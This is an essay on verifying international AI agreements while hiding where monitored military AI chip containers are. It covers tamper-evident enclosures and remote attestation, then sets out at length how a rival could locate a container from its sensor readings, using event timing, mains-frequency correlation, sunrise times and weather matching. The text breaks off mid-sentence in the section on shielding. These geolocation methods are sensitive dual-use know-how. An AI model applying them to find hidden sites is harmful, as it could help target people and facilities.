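# Keeping the location of monitored AI data centres secret: shielding, restricted data processing, code inspection and timing obfuscation

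## Monitoring a sealed data centre whose location stays secret

Verification of an international AI agreement means checking whether states keep their promises about how they build and use AI. Many proposals focus on hardware, because large AI systems run on specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike algorithms or data. Some of those chips will belong to armed forces, which do not like rivals to know where their equipment is. One proposed answer is the containerized data centre, a small data centre in a shipping container that both sides inspect once and its owner then moves to a secret place. Data streams from inside the container continue to show the rival that nobody has tampered with the chips and that they are used within the agreed rules, but the same streams may reveal the container's location.

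Suppose an army runs AI models for its intelligence staff on a few dozen chips in such a container. It has signed an agreement with a rival state that neither will train models above a certain size, and the rival wants proof that these chips are not used for such training. The army is willing to provide that proof but not the container's location, because a rival that knows the location can send a missile to it. In the field's terms, the army is the Prover, the monitored party that wants to show it complies without revealing its secrets. The rival is the Verifier, which checks compliance and may also try to learn more than the two sides agreed. In most treaties each state would be both Prover and Verifier.

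Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, worked out the container idea for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They treat it as a case of the transparency-security tradeoff, which arises because the openness that demonstrates compliance also gives the other side information it can use. The severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond what the Verifier needs to know, and what the Verifier's own intelligence services already know. If the rival's satellites have already photographed the container, for example, a sensor that confirms its position reveals nothing new. A Verifier who could walk through every data centre and find every chip in its declared place would have excellent evidence, but a military that counts those chips as part of its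 strength would never allow it. Harack and colleagues add that knowing a location can also help someone plan a cyber attack, even well short of war, and that civilian companies may mind much less about disclosing theirs.

Other proposals want the Verifier to know where the hardware is. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's informal account of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists the location of AI chips first among the things a verification system needs to know. The paper itself, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommends that states keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where any inspection or tracking of chips could reveal other secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend the same where it is feasible. An army that wants its chips close to the fighting cannot follow this advice, and some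 armies are choosing to put data centres on their bases. The US Army plans large ones at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Those sites have public addresses, whereas the container is meant for hardware that a state wants to hide.

### The techniques behind the proposal

An enclosure is a sealed, monitored physical boundary around computing hardware. Its main purpose is tamper evidence, meaning the owner may still be able to break in but cannot hide the break-in from the Verifier. Tamper resistance, by contrast, only makes breaking in slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues consider both very hard to achieve against a state willing to spend time and money.

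A cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from a larger body of data. It does not reveal the data, but if the Prover later produces altered data, the string will not match. To let the Verifier check a large amount of data while disclosing little of it, the Prover hands over commitments to many pieces of data, the Verifier picks a small fraction of them, and the Prover reveals only the data behind those.

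In remote attestation, hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The proof relies on a private key inside the chip, called the "root of trust". The Verifier can check the proof from a distance without knowing where the chip is, which makes it conceivable to monitor a container whose location is hidden.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA's recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which builds on TEEs and remote attestation. Harack and colleagues warn that NVIDIA did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a Prover that has the chips in its possession is well placed to mount such an attack.

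A liveness ping is a challenge that the hardware must answer promptly to show that it is still connected and unchanged. If every important component has to answer every few seconds, the Prover has little time to remove one and alter it. The method fails if the Prover has copied the hardware's keys. A missing answer is also poor evidence of cheating, since AI chips often break down for ordinary reasons.

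The time hardware takes to answer a ping limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so hardware that answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds must lie within 1,500 kilometres of the machine that sent it. Real networks are slower, so the true distance is smaller. Harack and colleagues describe this effect as a tool for governments that want to know where chips are. In the container scheme, the same effect leaks information about the data centre's location, independently of sound or vibration.

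### The container, step by step

The Prover starts with a standard shipping container of whatever size it chooses. Harack and colleagues suggest containers because they are generic, mobile and common, which is also why some militaries hide weapons in them. A container can also hold a useful amount of computing power, one or more "pods" of chips that work together on the same task, without needing rare infrastructure that would reveal its location.

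Engineers from both sides then examine the hardware together in a facility that both sides trust. They establish which components are inside, how the components connect, and that nothing else is there. If each side tested the equipment alone, the other could suspect it of planting something during the test, whichever side went first. Even a joint examination could miss hidden alterations made at the factory, because nobody knows how to check a finished advanced chip, with its tens of billions of transistors, without destroying it.

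After the inspection, the container's shell or a layer within it becomes the enclosure, and monitoring starts. The scheme uses several sensor streams in parallel, which could come from cameras, microphones, accelerometers, and instruments that record power use, heat and electromagnetic fields. Each device can have its own root of trust, so that a Prover would have to deceive all of them at once to open the container unnoticed. Harack and colleagues judge that a state may be able to steal one key, but that defeating several systems without setting off an alarm should be much harder.

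The Prover then takes the container wherever it likes. Every message to or from the container passes through network equipment that the Prover runs, so the Prover can disguise where the traffic begins and ends. The same equipment can add delay to keep ping times from revealing the location, as long as the answers still arrive soon enough to rule out tampering. The Prover can cut the connection at any time, but the Verifier would notice, and the agreement could require the Prover to return any container that is out of contact for more than a fixed number of seconds for reinspection.

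The sensors show only that the hardware is untouched. To prove what the chips compute, the container also sends the Verifier a stream of commitments to its computations. The Prover later brings the underlying data to a data centre on neutral ground, where software checks the data against the commitments and runs tests that the Verifier has prepared. Only the agreed result, such as pass or fail, leaves the neutral data centre. This is a privacy-preserving evaluation, and the Prover can ask for sensor readings to go through the same process. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully achieves this ideal, though they think current hardware could approximate it.

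The paper's general claims about monitoring are in some tension with what it admits about the hidden container. It says that correctly installed automated sensors in an ordinary data centre have no effect at all on the Prover's security, which is plausible when everybody knows the building's address. But a footnote in its discussion of sensor channels says that any local measurement with a time attached can be used to locate a military asset. Much of the case for parallel streams rests on the idea that more sensors give more confidence. In a hidden container, each added sensor is also another instrument that responds to the outside world and so could help reveal the location.

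Location leakage, meaning any information about the container's position that reaches the Verifier through the monitoring system, is accordingly the first problem they raise. Electromagnetic or acoustic signals in the data may have a recognisable local character, and a hostile Verifier might set off a loud event and see when it turns up in the readings. They offer five defences:

- shielding the container against sound and electromagnetic signals;
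- processing all the data in privacy-preserving evaluations and nowhere else;
- letting the Prover see the code of those evaluations, which it should examine with extreme care;
- choosing sensors with lower accuracy and coarser time resolution;
- obscuring the precise timing of events inside the enclosure.

Harack and colleagues expect none of these defences to be perfect, but they hope the defences might satisfy a Prover enough for a deal to happen. They call the whole approach "highly speculative until further work has been done", and they report no measurements of how much any of the five would reduce the leak.

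Harack and colleagues see two further difficulties. Armed forces may refuse to commit to every byte that their chips process, in which case only a less detailed agreement is possible. And nobody is allowed to repair the hardware after it leaves the inspection site, so the parties would have to plan for a certain rate of failure or make repeated trips. Harack and colleagues consider the time and money those trips would take, but the trips could also reveal the data centre's location. Both sides know where the inspection facility is, and a Verifier with good satellites could try to follow each container from the gate. Treating the sensor data would not prevent this, so the Prover would have to hide the container among ordinary freight.

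*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring the data that flow in and out of AI clusters, cites the survey by Harack and colleagues as one of three major studies that outline the field. The survey covers many methods besides the container, so the citation is little evidence that a hidden container would work.

### What an exact position is worth

The containers are already on the market. Anduril, an American arms company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sell a mobile data centre called Menace-I. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*, reported in June that AWS had named Anduril its preferred national security provider. A competitor, Armada, has put its Galleon data centre on a US Navy warship, where it works as an intelligence server. Both companies chose the standard-size shipping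 containers that the military already uses, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container*, the software company Palantir and Armada have also begun to deploy containers for combat zones, with NVIDIA's B300 AI chips inside. Armies buy these machines to process intelligence near the front. The reports confirm that the data centres to be monitored exist, but they mention no equipment for proving anything to a rival and so add nothing to what Harack and colleagues wrote about monitoring.

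Part of the demand comes from recent attacks on data centres with known locations. At the start of March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Gulf. AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery services failed across the region.

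It is less certain that Iran was aiming at military computing. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for its supposed support of the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military runs some of its workloads on AWS, but that outsiders don't know whether the strikes interrupted any of them. He adds that observers believe this to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict. He quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who says such an attack needs little precision because disabling some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

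Tom Keane, a senior vice president at Anduril, told The Washington Times that the Iranians had gone for "obvious, easy, massive targets" and that customers now wanted several of his company's units, spread over a wide area. Keane is selling the product, so he has reason to overstate the demand, but the reasoning is sound. A large data centre cannot be hidden, so its owner has to defend it, with missile defences if need be. A data centre in a container can do without much of that protection as long as the enemy does not know where it is.

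A leaked location does more harm the more precise it is. Knowing that a container is somewhere in a country of a million square kilometres gives an attacker almost nothing, but a drone with a camera could search an area of a few square kilometres. A Prover that fears a single leak can drive the container somewhere else, which makes the leaked location out of date. A leak in the monitoring itself is worse, because the sensors travel with the container and will reveal its next location too.

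Secrecy may also matter for stability between the two states. Harack and colleagues consider an arrangement in which states develop their AI models in large data centres at known sites and keep some of the computers that run finished models in hidden mobile containers. A state that struck first could destroy the known sites, but it would have to expect some of its enemy's containers to survive, so it would have less reason to strike. If the monitoring revealed where the containers were, an attacker could target them too, and this deterrent would be lost.

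### The MX missile

In 1979 the Carter administration decided to apply the same principle to nuclear weapons by basing 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. There would be 23 shelters for every missile. If the Soviet Union didn't know which shelters held missiles, it would have to attack all 4,600, rather than 200, to be sure of destroying every missile.

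The SALT II treaty, signed that same year, complicated the plan. It limited the number of missile launchers, so the Soviet Union had to be able to count the missiles without learning which shelters held them. Crews would assemble each missile in view of satellites, take it along a special road to its own group of 23 shelters, and then close the road with a barrier. From time to time they would uncover openings in the shelter roofs so that satellites could confirm that the group held only one missile. Afterwards a huge covered transporter would visit each shelter and either leave the missile there or only appear to do so.

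*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said that the missiles' survival under the plan depended on having enough shelters for the size of the Soviet threat and on what planners called "preservation of location uncertainty", which meant keeping occupied shelters indistinguishable from empty ones. A missile is heavy and strains the vehicle that carries it. Its equipment gives off heat, sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals, and its warheads emit radiation. The owner must suppress or imitate every such signature, which is why the empty shelters were to hold decoys as heavy as a real missile. A single overlooked difference would be enough to reveal which shelters were occupied, and the extra shelters would then offer little protection.

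Another weakness of any such scheme is that the owner cannot reliably tell whether the secret has been discovered. A Soviet analyst who found a revealing signature would have kept quiet until the knowledge was useful, and the Americans would have seen no difference. The Reagan administration dropped the shelter plan in October 1981, so nobody learned how well the deception would have worked.

Counting AI containers poses a different problem. A Verifier will actively look for undeclared AI clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, supplier information and open-source intelligence among the means of finding them. But a Verifier that spots an unfamiliar container from above cannot tell whether it is an illegal extra or one of the declared containers, whose locations it has agreed not to know. The count therefore has to come from other evidence, chiefly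 the chips. Harack and colleagues point out, for verification in general, that the supply of computing power is finite, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for hidden use.

The comparison with MX missiles fails on the point that matters most for location, because a container has to send readings about itself continuously to the very state that isn't supposed to find it. An MX missile was supposed to sit in its shelter and emit nothing, so the Soviet Union would have had to detect any signature from outside, and decoys are a good defence against that kind of search. (There were proposals to put sensors in missile silos, and the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons found that their messages could secretly reveal which silos were full.) A hundred empty containers parked around the country may make the real one harder to identify by satellite, but they don't disguise the readings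 it sends.

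## How sensor data can reveal where a container is

The readings that a container sends to the Verifier have times attached, because a record of an undisturbed container is worth little unless the Verifier knows which hours it covers. Those times are what a hostile Verifier would need after setting off a loud event, for which Harack and colleagues suggest an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake. The farther away the container is, the later the spike in its readings, so a small number of events in different places should be enough to locate it. They call this "triangulation" and leave the details out. The more exact word is multilateration, which means finding a position from the times at which signals from known places arrive. (Triangulation, strictly speaking, uses angles.)

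### From delays to a position

The time that a sensor records for an event is a simple sum:

recorded time = event time + distance ÷ wave speed + clock error

The Verifier knows when an event happened if it caused the event, and it knows roughly how fast the resulting wave travels. Suppose first that the container's clock is right. A tremor from a quarry blast travels at 6 kilometres per second and reaches the container's accelerometer after 50 seconds. The container must then be on a circle with a radius of 300 kilometres around the quarry. The tremor from a blast at another quarry arrives after 40 seconds, which puts the container on a circle with a radius of 240 kilometres around that one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a blast at a third place shows which one is the container's location.

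Now suppose that the clock is two seconds fast. Every delay looks two seconds too long, so the radius of every circle is 12 kilometres too large and the three circles no longer meet in one point. But the differences between the delays are still correct. The first tremor took ten seconds longer than the second, so the container is 60 kilometres farther from the first quarry than from the second. All places where this is true lie on a curve called a hyperbola. Three blasts give the Verifier two such curves. These may again cross at two points, in which case the Verifier needs a fourth blast to choose between them.

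The clock error is a third unknown beside the two map coordinates, so solving for it usually requires one more event. Similarly, a car's satellite navigation receiver needs signals from an extra satellite because its own clock is not accurate enough. The Verifier can sometimes do without the extra event, for instance when one of the two candidate points lies at sea.

The positions of the events also matter. If all the quarries lie north of the container, their circles cross at shallow angles, and an error of a few kilometres in the distances can move the crossing point much farther than that east or west. A Verifier that sets off its own events would want them on several sides of the container.

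A Verifier may be able to use ground tremors to estimate how far the container is from an earthquake, even if the container's clock is set wrong. An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The faster kind squeezes the rock along its path and travels through the Earth's crust at about 6 kilometres per second, and the slower kind shakes the rock sideways and travels at about 3.5. The gap between the two arrivals grows by roughly one second for every 8 kilometres, so a gap of 30 seconds means a distance of about 250 kilometres. An error in the clock's setting shifts both arrivals equally and doesn't change the gap. Seismologists have long used this gap to estimate the distance of an earthquake from a single instrument. A Verifier could do the same with the container's accelerometer, provided the readings are frequent enough to separate the two arrivals. If the container reports only one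 value a minute, both waves fall into the same reading, or into two neighbouring ones, for any earthquake within about 500 kilometres.

### What an error in timing costs

The Verifier calculates the error in distance by multiplying the error in timing by the speed of the wave. The figures below use only this multiplication and assume a perfect sensor and a perfectly known speed.

| Signal | Speed | Timing error of 1 millisecond | 1 second | 1 minute |
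|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300,000 km/s | 300 km | 300,000 km | 18 million km |
| Ground waves | about 6 km/s | 6 m | 6 km | 360 km |
| Sound in air | about 0.34 km/s | 0.34 m | 340 m | about 20 km |

No two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, and an electromagnetic pulse covers that distance in 67 milliseconds. If the container's clock records only whole seconds, the pulse is useless for measuring distance. A coarse clock hides much less when the signal is slower. Ground waves take nearly three minutes to cross a country 1,000 kilometres wide, and sound takes about 49 minutes. If the Prover rounds every time to the nearest minute, the Verifier can still measure distance to within 180 kilometres using ground waves, and to within about 10 kilometres using sound.

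A pulse that cannot be used to measure distance can still help the Verifier correct the container's clock. The pulse reaches every possible hiding place at practically the same moment, so the recorded time of its spike shows how far off the clock is. After correcting the clock, the Verifier can time a tremor or an explosion without the extra event.

Uncertainty about the wave's speed also causes errors, which a better clock cannot reduce. This hardly matters for radio waves. Sound travels through air at about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and 343 at 20 °C, and a wind of 10 metres per second along the path adds or subtracts another 3 per cent, or 9 kilometres over a distance of 300. Ground waves are harder to predict because they cross loose sediment slowly and deep rock quickly. Over a few hundred kilometres, the first tremor to arrive has often taken a faster route through the top of the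 mantle, at about 8 kilometres per second. A Verifier that misjudged a ground wave's average speed by 5 per cent would be wrong by 15 kilometres at a distance of 300, the same as with a clock error of two and a half seconds, so it would gain little from millisecond timing.

The Verifier can reduce this error by using seismologists' tables of travel times, which exist for many regions. A state could also place its own seismographs at known positions near the suspected area and compare their readings with the container's. The error grows with distance, so events close to the container give a more precise location. The same 5 per cent error is only 1.5 kilometres for a blast 30 kilometres away.

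### Events that nobody has to set off

A patient Verifier can wait for a natural earthquake instead of setting one off. Causing a minor earthquake inside a rival's territory would be an extreme step to take to find a few dozen chips, and seismologists in many countries would notice it. More than a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above occur in a typical year, along with far more small ones, and seismological agencies publish the time and place of each, often within minutes. Lightning strikes dozens of times a second around the world, and networks of radio receivers locate the strokes. The Verifier only has to keep the readings it is entitled to and compare them with public catalogues, so the attack need not leave any sign that the Prover could detect.

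Ordinary instruments can register distant events. Google's earthquake warnings for Android rely on the accelerometers in people's phones. When the Hunga Tonga volcano erupted in January 2022, home weather stations in Britain, more than 16,000 kilometres away, recorded a jump in air pressure about 15 hours later. If a barometer's clock was accurate to within a minute, someone with its readings could have used the wave's arrival time to place it on a circle around Tonga. The timing error would have been less than 20 kilometres, plus any error from winds along the way. Harack and colleagues do not include barometers in their list of sensors, though a designer might want one to detect an opened door.

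Tremors and bangs are harder to detect with a container's sensors than with phones or weather stations. A phone on a bedside table lies still at night, whereas an accelerometer inside a container full of chips sits a metre or two from cooling fans that never stop. The container's walls also keep out some of the signal. There seems to be no published test of how strong a tremor or bang must be to stand out against the fan noise, so nobody can yet say how many usable events a container would record in a month. It could be dozens near a quarry and none in a quiet region. The Verifier would also have to match each spike to the right event, which is harder with small earthquakes because there are so many of them. If the Verifier sets off an event itself, it knows exactly when to look.

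A spike can help locate the container even when the clock is too inaccurate for multilateration. Thunder rarely carries much beyond 20 kilometres, so if a microphone in the container records it, the container is within about 20 kilometres of a place where lightning struck shortly before. Lightning networks record where those strikes occurred. Comparing their records with the microphone data over several storms soon leaves few possible locations, because each recording of thunder rules out areas with no lightning nearby, and each day without thunder rules out areas that storms passed through. The clock only needs to be accurate to within a few minutes for this.

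### The mains frequency

Sharp events are occasional, so the Prover might be able to find and remove each spike before the data leave the container. Other outside influences affect the readings all the time, including the electricity if the container draws its power from the public grid.

Mains electricity alternates at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in the United States and Canada, but only approximately. The frequency drops when demand rises, until power stations respond, and it climbs when demand falls. Engineers call this fluctuation the electric network frequency (ENF) signal. It is almost the same everywhere on one grid at a given moment. A power sensor can pick it up directly, and it also gets into sound recordings as a faint hum. *InterGridNet* (2025), a paper on recognising the origin of audio recordings, distinguishes identifying which grid a recording comes from and locating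 the recording within that grid, which is harder because the differences between places are so subtle.

According to *On Spectrogram Analysis in a Multiple Classifier Fusion Framework for Power Grid* (2024), Hajj-Ahmad and colleagues showed in 2015 that a machine-learning classifier could identify the grid from the statistics of the fluctuations alone, without a reference recording from the same moment. This would often reveal little about the container's location, because most of continental Europe shares one grid and the Verifier already knows whose container it is. It would be more useful in the United States, which has separate eastern, western and Texan grids, and would matter a great deal if an army had secretly shipped a container abroad.

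Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2021), in *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals*, attempted the harder task of estimating location within a grid. They reasoned that a change in demand affects the surrounding area first, then spreads as neighbouring areas send more power. In the eastern United States, a large disturbance such as the failure of a major generator travels across the grid at about 500 miles (800 kilometres) per second. Each place is therefore affected by a different mixture of local and distant changes, and the mixtures should be similar for nearby places.

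To test this, they recorded the mains in College Park, Princeton and Atlanta simultaneously for ten hours. They estimated the frequency once a second and subtracted a three-second moving average, which removed the slow fluctuation that all three cities shared and left a fine jitter. Then they calculated how closely the jitter correlated between each pair of cities. The correlation fell roughly linearly with distance. Using this relationship, they could estimate the distance between Princeton and Atlanta from 15 minutes of data with an average error of about 24 miles (39 kilometres).

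That case was favourable because the three cities lie almost in a row along a densely populated part of the grid, and Garg and colleagues used the other two pairs of cities to draw the line. The figure is also the error in a single distance between two places, and finding a position requires several such distances. In the western United States, they found that Golden, Colorado, correlated much more weakly with the other three sites than those sites did with one another. They attributed this to its remoteness and to power lines that may have to go around mountains. The method measures something closer to the length of wire between two places than to their distance on a map.

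When they added Champaign and Raleigh to the eastern data, the straight line no longer worked, and they turned to cruder rules. If the unknown recording correlates better with Raleigh than with Atlanta, it probably comes from Raleigh's side of a line halfway between the two cities. They also sorted correlations into bands, so that a value above 0.9 meant a distance of 100 to 220 miles from the known city and a value below 0.55 meant more than 900 miles. Each rule rules out part of the map, and the recording should come from what is left. Longer recordings gave better results, as did combining the two sets of rules. But they derived the distance bands from the same five cities they tested on, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. Bands more than a hundred miles wide also will not single out a military base without recordings from many more than four known places.

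Garg and colleagues note that no public database holds simultaneous recordings from many points on a grid, but a state's intelligence service could make its own by plugging small recorders into the sockets of rented flats. It would also need a clean signal from the container. Garg and colleagues found that locating a recording within a grid requires the signal to exceed the noise by more than 20 dB, a factor of a hundred in power. Audio recordings reached 15 dB when they averaged the frequency over 16 seconds, 9 dB over 8 seconds, and less over one second, the interval that works best for the method. A microphone in the container would therefore reveal which grid it is on, but probably not where on that grid.

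A sensor on the power supply is more dangerous, since Garg and colleagues obtained all their location results from recorders connected to the mains. Its readings reveal the mains frequency if it samples the voltage many times a second, but not if it reports only the average power used each minute. The Prover can also run the container on a diesel generator, as armies in the field often do. The readings then show the generator's frequency, and the Verifier learns only that the container is off the grid.

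Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise a location from its frequency record. *On Spectrogram Analysis* mentions 2017 work by Yao and colleagues, who combined wavelets, a signal-processing technique, with a neural network, using data from a network of frequency recorders called FNET/GridEye. Garg and colleagues criticise one classifier of this general kind because it can only choose among the places in its training data. This may matter less to a Verifier that has a list of likely bases and can put a recorder near each.

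The failure of a large generator could also serve as a sharp event. Engineers work out which generator failed by comparing the times at which the drop in frequency reaches recorders in known places. A Verifier would do the reverse, using the known location of the generator to work out where the recorder is. At 800 kilometres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second produces a distance error of 80 kilometres, and a full second produces one of 800. This method therefore needs a more accurate clock than ground waves do, but a less accurate one than radio waves do.

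The mains frequency also makes it harder for a Prover to blur its clock. One of the earliest forensic uses of this frequency was to establish when someone made a recording, by matching the recording's hum against a record of the grid. A Verifier could restore the times in the container's data the same way. If a power sensor sends the frequency once a second and an accelerometer sends its readings alongside, removing the time stamps from both achieves little, because the Verifier can date both from the frequency.

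### Daylight

Any sensor that responds to daylight lets the Verifier time sunrise and sunset and compare them with the times it can calculate for every point on Earth. The midpoint between sunrise and sunset depends on the longitude, and the length of the day depends on the latitude. Sunrise moves westward over the ground at up to 0.46 kilometres per second, so a timing error of one minute shifts the estimated position by at most 28 kilometres east or west.

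Most of the evidence comes from solar panels, whose output starts around sunrise and stops around sunset. Chen, Iyengar and colleagues (2016), in *SunSpot*, used this to locate anonymous solar-powered homes. Chen and Irwin (2017), in *Weatherman*, tested the SunSpot method on ten solar sites with a reading every minute, and even at the best site it was wrong by about 12 kilometres. They add that the method needs more than six months of data, because finding the latitude requires readings from both the long days of summer and the short days of winter.

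Naumann, Goerke and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a far larger scale in *Geolocating Photovoltaic Systems using Geometry and Weather Data Correlation*. They used the output data of 1,428 solar installations, most of them in Europe, whose owners had uploaded it to a website. They were studying a risk to the power grid, since a hacker who controls many solar inverters (the devices that feed the panels' power into the grid) could do more damage if he knew where they were. They calculated each system's position by geometry alone, from the times it started and stopped producing power. With six months of readings taken every five minutes, half the estimates were within 108 kilometres of the true location and nine in ten were within 412 kilometres.

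With only two weeks of data, the typical error was 3,739 kilometres. Almost all of it was in latitude, because the length of the day barely changes over two weeks. The typical error in longitude was 75 kilometres, which is close to the limit set by sampling every five minutes, since the ground at European latitudes turns through about 45 kilometres in half that time. Some inverters switch on later in the morning than they could given the light, which pushed the estimates about 100 kilometres west until Naumann and colleagues corrected for it.

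Even if a container has no solar panels or windows, its steel shell warms up in the morning sun, and a thermometer near the shell would register the change. These readings would indicate the time of sunrise much less precisely than a solar panel's output, because cloud, wind and heat from the chips would all affect them. A delay of even twenty minutes, if the Verifier did not know to allow for it, could put the longitude estimate off by several hundred kilometres, so daylight alone seems a weak threat to the secrecy of a closed container's location.

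### Weather

Clouds and temperature reveal more about a container's location than the position of the sun does, because they differ from one valley to the next and never repeat exactly. Chen and Irwin showed this with hourly readings from electricity meters. They removed the locations and compared the readings with the weather at 35,000 places in the United States over four summer months.

Homes with air conditioning use more electricity on hot days. Chen and Irwin first correlated each home's daily consumption with the daily temperature at all 35,000 places and kept a cluster of about 300 where the fit was best. They then compared hourly data for the cluster. Because a house takes an hour or more to warm up, they used a statistical test for temperature changes that come before changes in consumption. They estimated each home's location by averaging the positions in the cluster, weighted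 by how well each fitted. The hourly comparison took about five minutes for the cluster. For all 35,000 places it would have taken 80 large servers eight and a half hours, which a state could also manage.

Chen and Irwin report an average error of 16.68 kilometres for homes, 9.84 for wind turbines and 5.12 for solar panels. The figure for homes rests on 100 homes in a single neighbourhood near Austin, Texas, so in effect it shows how recognisable the weather of one place is. Chen and Irwin expect the consumption of homes in a mild, steady climate like San Diego's to respond less to the weather. Accuracy depends on how strongly consumption follows the outside temperature. Homes with two air conditioners had an average error of about 12 kilometres, and homes with one about 17. Among the homes without air conditioning, the estimates for four were off by more than 200 kilometres and for another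 four by about 80. Eight errors of that size would push the average for 100 homes well above 20 kilometres, so the published average must leave them out.

Removing the date from the readings and leaving only the hour made almost no difference for homes whose consumption responded strongly to temperature. The pattern of hot and cool days was distinctive enough for the search to find both the correct dates and the correct place. Chen and Irwin also argue that a household could not hide the pattern with a battery, because one large enough to change the home's consumption over whole days would be far too expensive.

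Bean, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving the Privacy and Cybersecurity of Home Energy Data*, developed a similar attack with historical weather data and hourly solar output from more than 2,300 houses. The most thorough test is again that of Naumann and colleagues. Their second method ignores how much power a system produces and looks at how much the output at a given time of day has changed since the day before. The sun is in almost the same position on both days, a nearby tree casts almost the same shadow, and the panels face the same way, so most of the change must come from clouds. They express it as a number between −1 and 1:

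change = (today − yesterday) ÷ (today + yesterday)

They calculated the same quantity from satellite measurements of sunlight, on a grid of 5-kilometre squares, and searched for the square whose changes most resembled those of the solar power system. The table gives the median error in kilometres and, in brackets, the error that one estimate in ten exceeds.

| Readings | Two weeks of data | One month | Three months | Six months |
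|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 12.8 (328) | 8.9 (41) | 6.7 (18) | 6.0 (13) |
| Daily | 50.7 (8,150) | 20.0 (3,043) | 10.0 (34) | 7.4 (21) |

The satellite grid limits the best of these results, since an error of 6 kilometres usually means the estimate is in the right grid square or the one next to it. Half-hourly readings did worse than hourly ones, with a median error of 9.9 kilometres after six months, because averaging over an hour removed some of the noise. A single number per day, collected for six months, was almost as good as a number per hour.

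This weakens one of the defences that Harack and colleagues propose, which is to use sensors with coarser time resolution. Coarser resolution works well against an electromagnetic pulse and fairly well against a tremor. It gives almost no protection against weather once the Verifier has a few months of data, because the useful information is in the day-to-day changes. To hide those changes, a Prover would have to average its readings over much longer than a day, but a tamper sensor that reports only once a week would catch few intruders.

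It is uncertain how much of this applies to an AI container, since all these studies used houses, turbines and solar panels. The closest comparison is probably a home with air conditioning, because a container full of chips needs constant cooling, and its fans or chillers work harder when the air outside is hot. But weather accounts for a large part of a house's electricity use, whereas most of a container's electricity goes to the chips, whose consumption rises and falls with their workload. If the sensor reports only the total, changes in workload may hide the effect of the weather. If one sensor reports the cooling system's power and another the temperature of the incoming air, as an operator might want for ordinary maintenance, the Verifier has data much like a weather station's. An experiment with a real container could show quite cheaply whether the Verifier could then locate it to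 within 10 kilometres or 100.

### From an estimate to a target

An error of 6 kilometres leaves a circle of about 110 square kilometres, which is too large to target with a missile and rather large for a drone to search. The Verifier seldom has to search it all, because it already has some idea where a container could be. A container of AI chips needs power, a data connection and guards, so it is likely to be at a base, a depot or a port, and foreign intelligence services know where most of those are. If the likely sites are 50 kilometres apart, an estimate accurate to 15 kilometres is enough to choose among them, and the Verifier can then find the container in satellite pictures.

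The Verifier would also want to know how far to trust its estimate. Naumann and colleagues say that their methods still lack a measure of confidence, which most uses would require. With two weeks of hourly data, half the estimates are within 13 kilometres of the true location, but one in ten is off by more than 328 kilometres, and there is no way to tell from the result how accurate a given estimate is. An attacker with few missiles might hesitate to rely on it. Combining independent clues would help the Verifier, for example if the weather, the mains frequency and the timing of a tremor all pointed to the same base.

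A Prover that moves the container often has some protection against the slow methods. Naumann and colleagues tested no records shorter than two weeks, but their errors grow quickly as the record gets shorter. A record that mixes the weather of several places would also match none of them well, unless the Verifier noticed the moves and treated each stop separately. Moving helps less against methods that use sharp events, because a few tremors or explosions on the same day can reveal the container's position while it is still there.

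## Shielding against electromagnetic signals

Harack and colleagues list shielding the container as the first defence. A signal that never reaches the sensors leaves no trace in the data, so nobody has to find and remove it later. The Verifier also loses no information when the container is shielded against electromagnetic signals, because the sensors still respond to whatever happens inside it, with less background noise.

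An electromagnetic sensor could pick up outside signals that help reveal the data centre's location. Radio stations differ from region to region, and lightning and deliberate pulses have a time and place of origin. Wiring near the container gives off a hum at the mains frequency, and Garg and colleagues found that this hum carries faint traces of where on the grid it comes from. A Verifier might also have hidden a satellite navigation receiver among the sensors before the joint inspection. These signals differ greatly in frequency, so a metal wall that stops one completely may barely weaken another.

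### How a metal wall weakens a field

Engineers measure attenuation, the weakening of a signal by a barrier, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB of attenuation divides the signal's power by ten. Its field strength falls more slowly, by a factor of ten for every 20 dB.

A radio wave that hits a sheet of metal sets the electrons near the surface in motion. The moving electrons emit a second wave, which cancels most of the original wave on the far side of the sheet and also travels back as a reflection. At 800 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second), reflection weakens a wave that hits steel by about 70 dB.

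The rest of the wave enters the metal and drives currents there, which turn its energy into heat. This is absorption, and each further layer of metal removes the same fraction of what is left. The skin depth is the thickness over which the field falls to 37 per cent of its strength, a loss of about 8.7 dB:

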